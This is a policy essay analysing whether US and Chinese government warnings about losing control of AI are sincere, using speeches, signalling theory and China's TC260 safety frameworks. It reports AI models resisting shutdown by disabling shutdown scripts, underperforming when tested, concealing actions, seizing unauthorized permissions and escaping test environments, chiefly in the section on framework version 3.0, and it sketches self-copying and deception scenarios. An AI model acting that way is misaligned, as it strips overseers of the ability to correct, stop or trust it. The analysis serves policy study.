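# Sincerity and Strategy in Official US and Chinese Warnings about AI Loss of Control

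## What have the two governments said about losing control of AI?

The governments of the United States and China have both warned that people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their warnings carry unusual weight because companies in the two countries build most of the world's strongest AI systems. American officials included the danger in an executive order and a joint declaration in 2023, but the next administration dropped the theme in 2025. China's ambassador raised it at the United Nations in 2023, and President Xi Jinping raised it at a Shanghai conference in 2026. Some observers think the warnings reflect real worry, while others see a bid for influence over the world's AI rules or expect both governments to drop the warnings whenever they get in the way of growth or a technological lead.

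Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. This does not require the system to have feelings or malice. It would be enough for a system to copy itself to outside computers to finish a task and hide this from its operators. The worry is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because weaker systems lack the skill to get around the people who run them.

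Control also depends on who holds the model. Some developers release models with open weights, which means they publish the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behavior, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer then can't recall the copies or switch them off, as it could if the model ran only on its own computers. Many of China's leading developers publish their weights, so when a Chinese official promises to keep AI under control, the promise partly concerns models running on other people's computers.

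### Three things that sound alike

Collections of official quotations tend to mix three kinds of statement. Warnings of misuse are about people, such as censors or hackers, who do harm with a system that works as intended. Warnings of loss of control are about a system that people can no longer control. General calls for AI to stay "under human control" state a goal but don't necessarily claim that there is any danger, and an official could make one about weapons, driverless taxis or foreign software.

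A call for precautions can easily be misreported as a warning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to coordinate on AI, keeps a compilation of Chinese statements called *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In the July 2026 edition, MIRI introduced a line from Xi's Shanghai speech by saying he had warned that AI "could escape human control". In the line itself, Xi called for refining measures against loss of control and made no claim about what AI could do. The paraphrase had some basis, since people don't prepare for events they think impossible, but by October the compilation no longer included it.

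### One Chinese word for safety and security

Translation also makes Chinese statements harder to interpret, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English-language debate, "AI safety" usually means keeping a system from causing accidents or acting against its makers' intentions, while "security" suggests attackers, spies and the state. A translator has to pick one, and the choice can affect whether a Chinese official seems to be talking about AI misbehaving or about state security.

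In May 2023 Xi chaired a meeting on national security that took up AI. As the Associated Press reported in *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023), the official summary mentioned the "security governance" of AI alongside the need to "safeguard political security", which in Party language means the Party's hold on power. On the same day hundreds of scientists and executives, most of them in the West, signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The two could easily have been mistaken for the same warning, but the Chinese one also covered threats to the Party's rule.

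Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, has pressed this point hardest. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated in the English version as "AI safety and security", and some Western analysts took it as agreement on catastrophic risk. Colville compared the pledge with standards that China's internet regulator released the following March, to which ten of the seventeen companies had contributed. Those standards list 31 risks and require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions. Some of the risks would be familiar in any country, but violations of "core socialist values" come first. The comparison shows what the regulator checks before a chatbot reaches the public, but it does not rule out that *anquan* can also refer to operators losing control of a system. Colville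 notes that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sees the term widening to include that concern.

Even Beijing's own English translations can shift the meaning. In his Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, Xi (2026) uses the stock phrase 发展和安全并重, which means giving equal weight to development and *anquan*. In the official English of the bilingual text, China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The English omits the idea of equal weight, so foreign readers get a sentence that puts more emphasis on safety than the one the Chinese audience heard.

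"Controllable" (可控), which often follows *anquan* in Chinese documents, is no clearer. According to *Technological trade-offs* (2026), an article in The Economist, when Xi applied the word to AI in 2017, he meant that China should make the technology at home under the government's authority. The Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控), literally "lose control", so that is the word to look for in the official record.

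### From the Security Council to Davos

The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI on July 18, 2023. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, told the other members that the world must keep the technology from becoming a "runaway wild horse", as MIRI quotes him. He asked them to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Zhang was warning of loss of control, though loosely and without saying in these remarks how it might happen, and calling for human control. He also spoke of "autonomous machine killing", so at least part of the worry was about weapons. *Chinese envoy calls for multilateralism in AI governance*, a China Daily report by Minlu Zhang (2023), reports that the ambassador called AI a "double-edged sword" whose effects depend on how people use and regulate it, which is closer to a warning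 of misuse.

Reuters' *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'* reports that the United States warned that day against using AI to censor or repress people. This warning was about misuse rather than loss of control, and nearly everyone in the room must have understood that it was aimed at China.

Four months later, on November 1 and 2, 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and more than two dozen other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. Much of it is general, such as the wish that AI be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". But in the passage on frontier AI, the signatories named intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as separate sources of substantial risk. Alignment is the researchers' term for getting a system to pursue what its makers and users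 want. The signatories were therefore warning of loss of control in the technical sense, and more precisely than either government's diplomats had at the Security Council. However, the wording was negotiated and the declaration has no legal force, so it is weak evidence of what any one signatory believed.

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The agreement called for human control over one kind of decision, and the two leaders could have made it without believing that any AI system would ever act against its instructions.

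On January 21, 2025, Chinese vice premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos that if "reckless competition among countries" over AI continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", a term for a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Ding called for robust rules under the United Nations so that AI would be "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not "Pandora's Box". MIRI lists these remarks among its promising signals, but the danger they describe is an uncontrolled race between states. They don't mention people misusing AI or AI disobeying people, and they fit best with the general calls for governance that China had been making since its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

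### What Xi said in 2026

In April 2026, The Economist said in *Technological trade-offs* that Xi had raised a potential technical loss of control over frontier AI, "perhaps for the first time", in a speech "early this year". It did not identify the speech. Two speeches, given ten days apart, could be the one it meant, and the official record of both is odd.

Xi gave the first speech to ministers and provincial leaders on January 20 at the Central Party School in Beijing. CCTV's same-day broadcast, translated as *Xi Jinping Delivered an Important Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2026), mentions the technological revolution only as a change to watch. Four days later, according to the consultancy Trivium China, the state news agency Xinhua disclosed that the balance between AI development and its security risks had featured prominently in the speech. An early February New York Times article,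 reprinted as The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), reported that Xi had told officials China must not let AI "spiral out of control". The article cites state media and almost certainly refers to this speech. But that phrase is missing from the version the Party journal Qiushi printed on April 30, *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话* (Xi, 2026). It acknowledges only that AI has brought "some latent hidden dangers" (一些潜在隐患) and does not use the word *shikong* ("loss of control"). Qiushi may have edited the text, or Xinhua may have drawn on remarks that the journal left out.

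The order was reversed for the second speech, which Xi gave on January 30 to the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials. His subject was "future industries", a group that includes quantum technology, fusion energy and robots with AI. Xinhua's summary the next day, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS in *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), reports that Xi asked officials to "guard against related risks" but names no specific risks. Qiushi printed the whole speech about four months later. Xi (2026), in *前瞻布局和发展未来产业*, calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response against new risks, and lists technology getting out of control (技术失控) first, followed by ethical breakdown and the abuse of data. So Xi had used the wording in the closed meeting, and the first public summary left it out. But he applied it to future industries as a group,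 not to AI alone.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research center, calls Xi's speech in Shanghai that summer his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI (Arcesati, in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*). If the New York Times account is right, Xi had said something very similar six months earlier. It seems safe to say only that, among these speeches, the Shanghai one is the first whose published text has Xi applying *shikong* to AI itself.

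Xi's tone was already changing. On July 8 he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from saying that AI might go wrong to saying that it is going wrong.

Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai before heads of state and government and the heads of international organizations. His address contained all three kinds of statement. Under the second of four headings, he asked governments to "prevent abuses and malicious use", which concerns misuse, and in the same sentence to "ensure that AI is always under human control", which is the general call. In a widely quoted line near the end, he said they must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese, which is slightly more pointed, governments must improve those measures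 more promptly the faster AI advances. This counts as a warning of loss of control, but a brief one. Xi did not say who might lose control of what, how likely it was, or which measures he meant.

Arcesati thinks the phrase probably refers to AI systems misbehaving. She sees another hint of this in Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), because inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design. But she doubts the speech shows that Chinese leaders worry about alignment as Western researchers understand it. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before had used "human control" more broadly, to mean preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. Straight after asking for human control, Xi objected to countries "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The Associated Press, in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*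 (2026), connected this complaint with American limits on technology exports.

### What American leaders said

The Biden administration's language was strongest in the autumn of 2023. Speaking to the UN General Assembly that September, Biden wanted to be sure that "we govern this technology, not the other way around". His executive order on AI, signed on October 30, was more specific. Among the dangerous abilities that could bring a model under the order's special rules, it listed "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Unlike Xi's line in Shanghai, this warning describes how control could be lost. The same list included help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, so the order covered misuse and loss of control together, as the Bletchley summit would two days later.

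President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit of world leaders in Paris, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He presented worry about safety as a way of losing a race, and did not discuss loss of control.

American leaders' language thus changed with the president, while Xi's grew more explicit over the first half of 2026. These changes in wording are not enough to show that Washington stopped caring as Beijing began to. A leader who fears machines that deceive their makers would ask for measures to "forestall loss of control", but so would one who mainly fears a chatbot that undermines the Party, or one who is responding to a nervous public. Sheehan told The Economist that it is hard to know whether China's elite worries about the technology itself or about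 the public anxiety around it. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests another motive in the same forum as Arcesati: now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, a country that wants to lead has to show that it shares other countries' concerns. Biden's motives are also uncertain, since his administration could have chosen its phrases because it feared deceptive machines or because it wanted to set the world's rules while American companies were ahead.

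## How can a sincere warning be told from a strategic one?

Observers explain the warnings in three main ways. In the concern reading, officials warn of loss of control because they believe the risk is real. In the leadership reading, they warn to gain influence over the world's AI rules and over other countries. In the development-first reading, officials may or may not believe the risk is real, but they set their warnings aside whenever these conflict with growth or a technological lead.

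If the concern reading is right, officials should be warning their own ministries and companies as well as foreigners, paying people to test models for the danger, and occasionally accepting rules that slow their own firms. Their language should also follow the evidence, becoming sharper after a model does something alarming even if no summit is coming up. If the leadership reading is right, warnings should cluster around international conferences, come with a proposal for an organization that the speaker's country would host or a rule that would mostly bind its rival, and fade when no foreigners are listening. If the development-first reading is right, the government is likely to soften or postpone safety rules that would hold up products it wants.

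These readings can all be true of the same government. The concern and leadership readings describe motives, and an official can fear runaway AI while also wanting his own country to write the rules for it. The development-first reading describes priorities, so it is compatible with either motive. A government may sincerely believe that people could lose control of AI but think this unlikely, decades away, or less pressing than unemployment. It would then mean its warnings but still overrule them most of the time. It might even race to build AI because it is afraid, if it trusts its rival less than itself. So evidence that a government puts growth first shows that it gives its warnings little weight, not that they are insincere.

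Motive is harder to establish, because a worried government and an ambitious one would use much the same words. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem in other settings, including job interviews and nuclear crises.

### What talk can tell a listener for free

Economists use "cheap talk" for a statement that carries no direct penalty for the speaker, whether or not it is true. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows that such talk can still be informative. In its example, an employer has a demanding job and an easy one, and doesn't know how able an applicant, Sally, is. Suppose that Sally would enjoy the demanding job if she were able and would struggle in it if she weren't. The employer can then believe what she says about her ability, because a lie would land her in the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it regardless, she would claim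 to be able in either case, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

Most diplomacy falls between these cases. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a speaker who has information that a listener needs in order to act, when the two want similar but not identical things. They found that the speaker in effect divides the possible truths into bands and reports only which band the truth falls in. The more similar the two sides' preferences, the more the listener can learn.

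Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing knows how dangerous frontier AI is on a scale from 0 to 1. Washington thinks every value equally likely and will take precautions to match its best guess. Beijing wants those precautions to be 0.1 higher than the danger warrants, because it benefits from a slower America. Exact reports would fail, because Beijing would always add a little and Washington would always subtract it. But Beijing can still communicate with two words, "minor" for dangers below 0.3 and "serious" for anything above. Washington will then guess the midpoint of each band, 0.15 for "minor" and 0.65 for "serious". If the true danger is 0.2, Beijing would like Washington to believe 0.3. "Serious" would overshoot that by 0.35 and "minor" would undershoot it by only 0.15, so Beijing does better by honestly saying "minor".

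The cut-off of 0.3 is the point where Beijing is indifferent between the two words. If the cut-off is *x* and the desired exaggeration is *b*, then *x* + *b* must lie halfway between the two guesses, *x*/2 and (1 + *x*)/2, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*. If *b* is 0.25 or above, no useful cut-off remains. Beijing would say "serious" whatever it knew, so Washington would be right to ignore it. The calculation is the same if Washington gives the warning and Beijing receives it.

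So vagueness, like that of Xi's line in Shanghai about forestalling loss of control, does not prove bad faith, because an honest speaker might also be vague if listeners expect some exaggeration. In the model, the value of a warning also depends on how far the two governments' interests overlap. They overlap in part, because an AI system that escaped its operators in either country could do damage in both, but each government would gain if the other slowed down more than it needed to. Warnings about loss of control therefore carry some information, but not much.

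People who share a language usually start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Farrell and Rabin concede, however, that nothing in game theory stops a listener from treating all talk as noise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It treats official statements as noisy evidence that can still shift a rival's beliefs if officials keep stressing the same aims over time.

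### Four ways to put a price on a warning

A government can make its warning more credible by taking an action that would harm its own interests if the warning were insincere. The action need not harm a sincere government, as Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. An observer can then reason that an insincere government would probably not have taken it.

Political scientists long worked with two versions of this idea, which Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, set out for military crises. A leader who ties his hands makes it harmful to himself to break his word later, for example by making a promise so public that voters would punish him for dropping it. A leader who sinks costs spends money at once that he can't recover, as when he mobilizes troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, because they would lose more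 than they gained. They also do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands raises the risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not hold in every real case.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types differ both in when the government incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does next. Separating these differences gives two more types. Installment costs come later, whatever the government does. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Reducible costs come first, but the government can recover them by following through. Bomb shelters, for example, are a good investment only if the state is not bluffing about war.

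Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

| Mechanism | When the government pays | Can it avoid or recover the cost? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, by keeping its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
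| Installment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | Accounting for how data centers use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, by following through | Investment in AI models that people can interpret |

The last example, research into what goes on inside a model, is the least obvious. It costs money up front, and the resulting tools are useful to a government that really intends to check its models but not to one that only wants to look careful.

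The AI examples fit the definitions only loosely. CSET also lists licensing requirements among the sunk costs, but companies bear much of that burden, and a later government can repeal the rule. Real signals are usually mixtures, as Quek points out, and pure cases may hardly exist. In *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024), Dan Altman and Quek collected international relations scholars' examples of sunk costs and found almost no clear-cut ones. The four types are therefore most useful for analyzing the parts of a single act. A national testing center, for example, involves construction (sunk), annual salaries (installment) and perhaps a minister's public promise to publish the results (tied hands). If the government later loses interest, it can stop paying the salaries.

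Some evidence suggests that people respond to signals roughly as the theory predicts. Quek asked 1,707 American adults to imagine that country X had threatened war over a piece of territory. Each read about one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10. The small drop at 2 could be chance, but a cost of 2 clearly did not make the threat more credible. The same was true when the signal tied hands or committed X to installments, and with installments even a cost of 10 brought no clear gain over 0. Only reducible costs raised credibility at every step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) found that both of Fearon's signals also affected how members of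 Israel's parliament judged a country's resolve.

These experiments concerned threats of war, and they measured whether observers were impressed, not whether the observers' judgments were right. Still, if the pattern carries over to AI, a token safety budget may persuade nobody.

### An example with odds

An observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much an act that requires sacrifice should change their mind. They start with the odds between two explanations before seeing the evidence, then multiply those odds by the ratio of how likely the evidence was under each. The explanations have to exclude each other, so this example assumes that a government either fears loss of control and gives that fear some weight, or doesn't believe in the danger and warns only to gain influence. All the numbers below are invented.

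An observer starts out thinking that a government's warnings about losing control of AI are equally likely to come from worry or ambition. The head of government then gives a grave speech on the subject. The observer thinks a worried government and an ambitious one are each 90% likely to give such a speech. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and neither this speech nor ten more like it would change the odds.

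Then the government adopts a rule that delays new models from the companies it most wants to succeed. The observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a worried government would do this and a 5% chance that a merely ambitious one would. A worried government is therefore six times as likely to adopt the rule, so the odds that the worry is real are now six to one, or about 86%.

If the rule never comes, the odds change much less. Its absence was 70% likely under the first explanation and 95% likely under the second, so the odds fall to about 0.74 to one, a 42% chance that the government is worried. Even a frightened government would usually fail to pass such a rule, so its failure to do so is weak evidence about its fears. A critic who treats every missing safety law as proof of insincerity is assuming that sincere governments nearly always pass such laws.

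The inputs are guesses, but writing them down shows where two people disagree. Someone who thinks the ambitious government would delay its champions 20% of the time, perhaps because it likes to control big companies, gets a ratio of 1.5 from the same rule. Two costly acts multiply the odds twice only if they are independent evidence. If both came from the same political campaign, the second adds little.

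### When a cost misleads

The 5% in that example is a shaky guess, because governments do expensive things for many reasons. Yoder calls this problem ambiguity and illustrates it with the South China Sea, where China may be pressing its claims for the sake of natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. Foreigners can see China pressing its claims but can't tell which of these goals it is pursuing.

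In both China and the US, burdensome AI rules are weak evidence that a warning is sincere when they also serve other goals. China's testing standards for chatbots impose real work on companies, but violations of "core socialist values" head their list of risks, so a Party that cared only about censorship would have reason to impose them too. American limits on chip exports cost American firms sales, but a government that wanted only to hold back a rival would accept that loss. The parts of a rule that serve no other purpose are better evidence of sincerity. An example is a requirement to test whether a model deceives its overseers or tries to copy itself elsewhere, since such tests don't help with censorship and do little for trade.

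A large sacrifice can also fail to show that a warning is sincere. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state may gain more from being trusted than a restrained state does, and will then be at least as willing to make the sacrifice. By the same logic, a government that hoped to write the world's AI rules might consider a well-funded safety institute worth the money.

Yoder argues that a rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. In the early 2000s some American observers noted that China would probably have gone along with American-led institutions even if it meant to overturn them one day, because cooperation kept its economy growing. By the same reasoning, an observer can learn less from a call for AI restraint when it comes from a country that is behind, since that country has less to give up. The Biden administration warned of loss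 of control while American companies were ahead, so it seemed to have more to lose from restraint, though rules can also protect a leader from the competitors behind it.

Leaders also change. Fearon doubted that a government could tie its hands far into the future because, in a passage that Yoder quotes, "leaders and circumstances change over time." Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. The usual models treat a state's aims as fixed, but elections can replace the people who hold them, and the same people can want different things once they have more power. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order is considerable evidence about how reliable an American promise on AI is over ten years, but almost none about whether Biden's officials meant the order when they wrote it.

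Parts of the same government can hold different views at the same time. A foreign ministry may warn of runaway AI because the warning is well received abroad, while scientists advising another ministry believe it and the officials who fund industry have given it little thought. There may then be no single answer to whether "China" or "the United States" is sincere. Private companies complicate the question further. They do much of the work on AI, as CSET notes, and their interests can differ from their government's. Foreign observers may not distinguish between the two. According to Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers interpreted the Go-playing program of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

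Secrecy especially hurts honest governments, because a government might cancel a dangerous training run or pay for years of classified testing without outsiders seeing it. Publishing the details would make the signal stronger, but it could also give a rival useful knowledge. Patell and Guest describe an extreme case in which a country might have to let others track much of the computing power on its territory to show that it had no hidden advanced AI systems. Few governments would agree to that, so observers will often have to judge sincerity from acts that require little sacrifice and that governments choose to show.

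### Who was meant to hear it?

Another test is to check whether officials addressed a warning to foreigners or to their own side. This audience test applies Farrell and Rabin's question about why a speaker would want to be believed, and it doesn't require estimating what a government gives up by issuing the warning. A government that seeks influence abroad has an obvious reason to alarm diplomats at the United Nations, but much less reason to alarm its own provincial governors, who have no vote on global AI rules and may slow down local projects if they take the warning seriously.

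By this test, many of the best-known Chinese statements are weak evidence of concern. Zhang was addressing the Security Council, Ding was addressing the World Economic Forum in Davos, and Xi's audience in July 2026 included foreign heads of state. Xi's speech to the Politburo in January 2026 deserves more weight, because the first public summary left out his mention of technology getting out of control. That omission would make little sense if the remark was meant to impress foreigners. If an observer thinks such a remark is 40% likely from a worried leader and 20% likely from one who only wants influence (invented numbers again), it should double the observer's odds that the leader is worried. The remark would be stronger evidence if Xi had been talking about AI alone, and if the Party's own journal had not later printed the speech.

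Biden's executive order also does fairly well, since it instructed American agencies and put demands on American companies. But he signed it two days before the Bletchley summit, so foreign governments were surely part of the intended audience. Dismissals of the risk deserve the same treatment as warnings. When Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety", he was addressing world leaders in Paris, and a government that wants to look confident abroad may be more worried than it lets on.

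Looking at what officials tell their own side removes only one motive for insincerity, the wish to influence foreigners. Ministers still exaggerate dangers to win budgets, subordinates repeat whatever the leader said last, and a leader can invoke loss of control to justify a firmer grip on private companies.

Comparing what a government tells two audiences works best when it issues the same statement to both at the same time. For example, the Chinese text of Xi's Shanghai address gave development and safety equal weight, but the official English version left out the equal weighting. Someone may have wanted foreigners to hear more about safety than the Chinese public did, or a translator may just have been smoothing out a stock phrase.

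## What suggests that China's warnings are sincere?

The best evidence that China's warnings are sincere comes from technical documents and from the scientists around the government, and much less from speeches to foreigners. Every September since 2024, TC260, China's main standards committee for cybersecurity and AI, has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI. The framework lists the dangers of AI and proposes countermeasures. Loss of control has been on the list from the start, but the latest version treats it much more seriously than the first did.

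### From a distant risk to reported incidents

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks and puts "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" last. It warns of AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and "attempting to seize control from humans". This is loss of control in the full sense, but the framework classes it as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children. For this risk, the table of countermeasures points to only one sentence, which asks for "emergency management and control measures" in government departments, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. Such measures would do little about a system that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere.

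The list also includes the risk that "certain countries" will use export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips and software. This is a complaint about American policy, and the drafters repeated it in 2026. So including a risk on the list does not prove that engineers seriously worry about it.

Version 2.0, which TC260 released on September 15, 2025, hardly changed the description of the risk. In the translation published in China Daily (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*), the drafters wrote that "it cannot be excluded" that AI would make sudden leaps in intelligence, and they repeated the earlier list of self-replication, self-awareness and power-seeking. But they also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles and added an appendix on trustworthy AI that puts human control first.

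In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) quote the appendix's demand for a "human control system" at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. The drafters also proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". In engineering, a circuit breaker automatically halts a system that crosses a set limit. One-click control would let an operator stop the system by hand, though both measures work only if the system can't interfere with the switch.

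Version 2.0 uses "loss of control" to describe misuse as well as runaway AI. It warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists might learn from a model how to make them.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on September 14, 2026, describes things that had already happened. Its preface says that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems and progress speeds itself up. In the official English, which MIRI quotes, the possibility that this "may exceed human anticipation and control" "demands attention and vigilance". The fourth risk listed is behavior that departs from what people expect (行为偏离预期), which had no equivalent among the model risks in version 1.0. To finish a task, the framework says, a model may take permissions and resources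 without authorization, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A box beside this entry gives examples from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after users told them to shut down. Some recognized that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others escaped their test environments and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. The box names no companies, but the break-ins resemble incidents that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had disclosed in the preceding weeks. The drafters concluded that such behavior makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety test results harder to trust. A model that disables its shutdown script would also defeat the one-click control they had recommended a year earlier.

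If China's warnings reflect real concern, official language should follow the evidence, and here it did. TC260 publishes every September regardless of events, so the timing is not evidence of concern, but the content changed from a scenario that resembled fiction to a description of particular failures. A government that only wanted to sound responsible abroad could have stopped at the general principle. However, the new description relies on published reports rather than tests by Chinese regulators, and repeating alarming news takes little effort.

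Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. They note that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they expect that to continue. Version 3.0 still calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). These facts help show how much weight China gives to loss of control, but the drafters could give it little weight and still mean what they wrote.

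### Written for Chinese companies or for foreign governments?

Sheehan and Singer, both of the Carnegie Endowment, considered whether version 2.0 of the framework was written mainly to impress other countries and concluded that its main audience was Chinese standards bodies, ministries and AI developers. That makes the framework stronger evidence of real concern. Version 1.0 had quickly led to work on domestic technical standards, and the contributors to version 2.0 included Alibaba and Huawei, which would have to apply any resulting standards. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, likewise classes the first version as applying mainly to the private sector.

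Sheehan and Singer also point out that TC260 released the document at China's annual Cybersecurity Week, which they call "a thoroughly domestic event", although the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week. At the UN, China instead presented a plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. According to Xinhua's *China to unveil new version of AI safety governance framework* (2025), that year's Cybersecurity Week opened in Kunming, with forums on topics such as government system security and personal data protection. TC260 released version 3.0 at the same annual event, this time in Jinan.

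Other facts suggest that TC260 also had foreigners in mind. In the first paragraph of version 1.0, it said that it had written the framework to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and it later called for study of an international alliance that would give developing countries more say. It has issued every version in both English and Chinese. According to the official statement on version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the framework would advance cooperation "under multilateral mechanisms". A state newspaper headlined its English report on version 2.0 *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). In version 3.0, TC260 went further and named the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had launched two months earlier, as a platform for global rules.

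Sheehan and Singer acknowledge this second audience, saying that China also wants to "lead by example". Their conclusion seems right, but the choice of venue is the weakest part of their argument, because an official can post a bilingual document from Kunming as easily as from New York. The framework's use at home matters more because the CAC, like Farrell and Rabin's job applicant, would hurt itself by lying there. If it filled the guidance for its own standards writers with dangers it thought imaginary, its own engineers would work on the wrong problems.

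The framework may influence regulation even though it isn't binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, acknowledges that version 3.0 is not mandatory but expects that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, expected new Chinese standards to build largely on version 1.0. However, a company can ignore the passages on shutdown without penalty until they become a rule. The CAC could also include those passages without wasting anyone's time if everyone there understands that they are only for show.

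The preface to version 3.0 warns about loss of control as strongly in Chinese as in English. The Chinese text says the danger that AI may outrun human control "needs attention and vigilance" (需要予以关注和警惕). In Xi's Shanghai address, by contrast, the message was milder in Chinese than in English.

State media coverage offers less support. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report for the Chinese public, officials discussed contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, the duties of companies and help for the Global South. None of them mentioned loss of control, and a viewer could have thought the framework was about product compliance. But China Daily's English excerpts from Wen's interview did not mention it either, so Beijing does not seem to have been reserving the subject for foreign audiences. It is more likely that most officials who work on AI safety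 spend their time on other issues.

### How scientists' worries could reach the leadership

If China's leaders, and not only its standards writers, are sincerely concerned, they must have heard about the danger from people they take seriously. Some of the country's most eminent scientists have been talking about it for years. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, has won the Turing Award, the field's highest honor. His colleague Xue Lan is a leading scholar of public policy. Both co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which warns of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". It appeared in *Science* in May 2024, less than four months before TC260 released version 1.0.

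In 2025 Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", according to MIRI. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences addressed the UN Security Council in July 2023, at the meeting where Ambassador Zhang spoke of a runaway horse. Zeng went much further, saying that AI might cause human extinction and that nobody had given a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) "any practical reasons" to protect people. He also signed an open letter that year calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments.

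These scientists are well known abroad partly because they speak to foreigners so often. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* looks at three who get less foreign coverage, mostly through Chinese speeches and articles that nobody promoted in English. The newsletter argues that these would be a very poor way to spread propaganda to foreigners. One of the three, Zhang Bo, helped found AI research in China. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the machines were about as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, are unpredictable. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, which gives him a reason to stress the problem.

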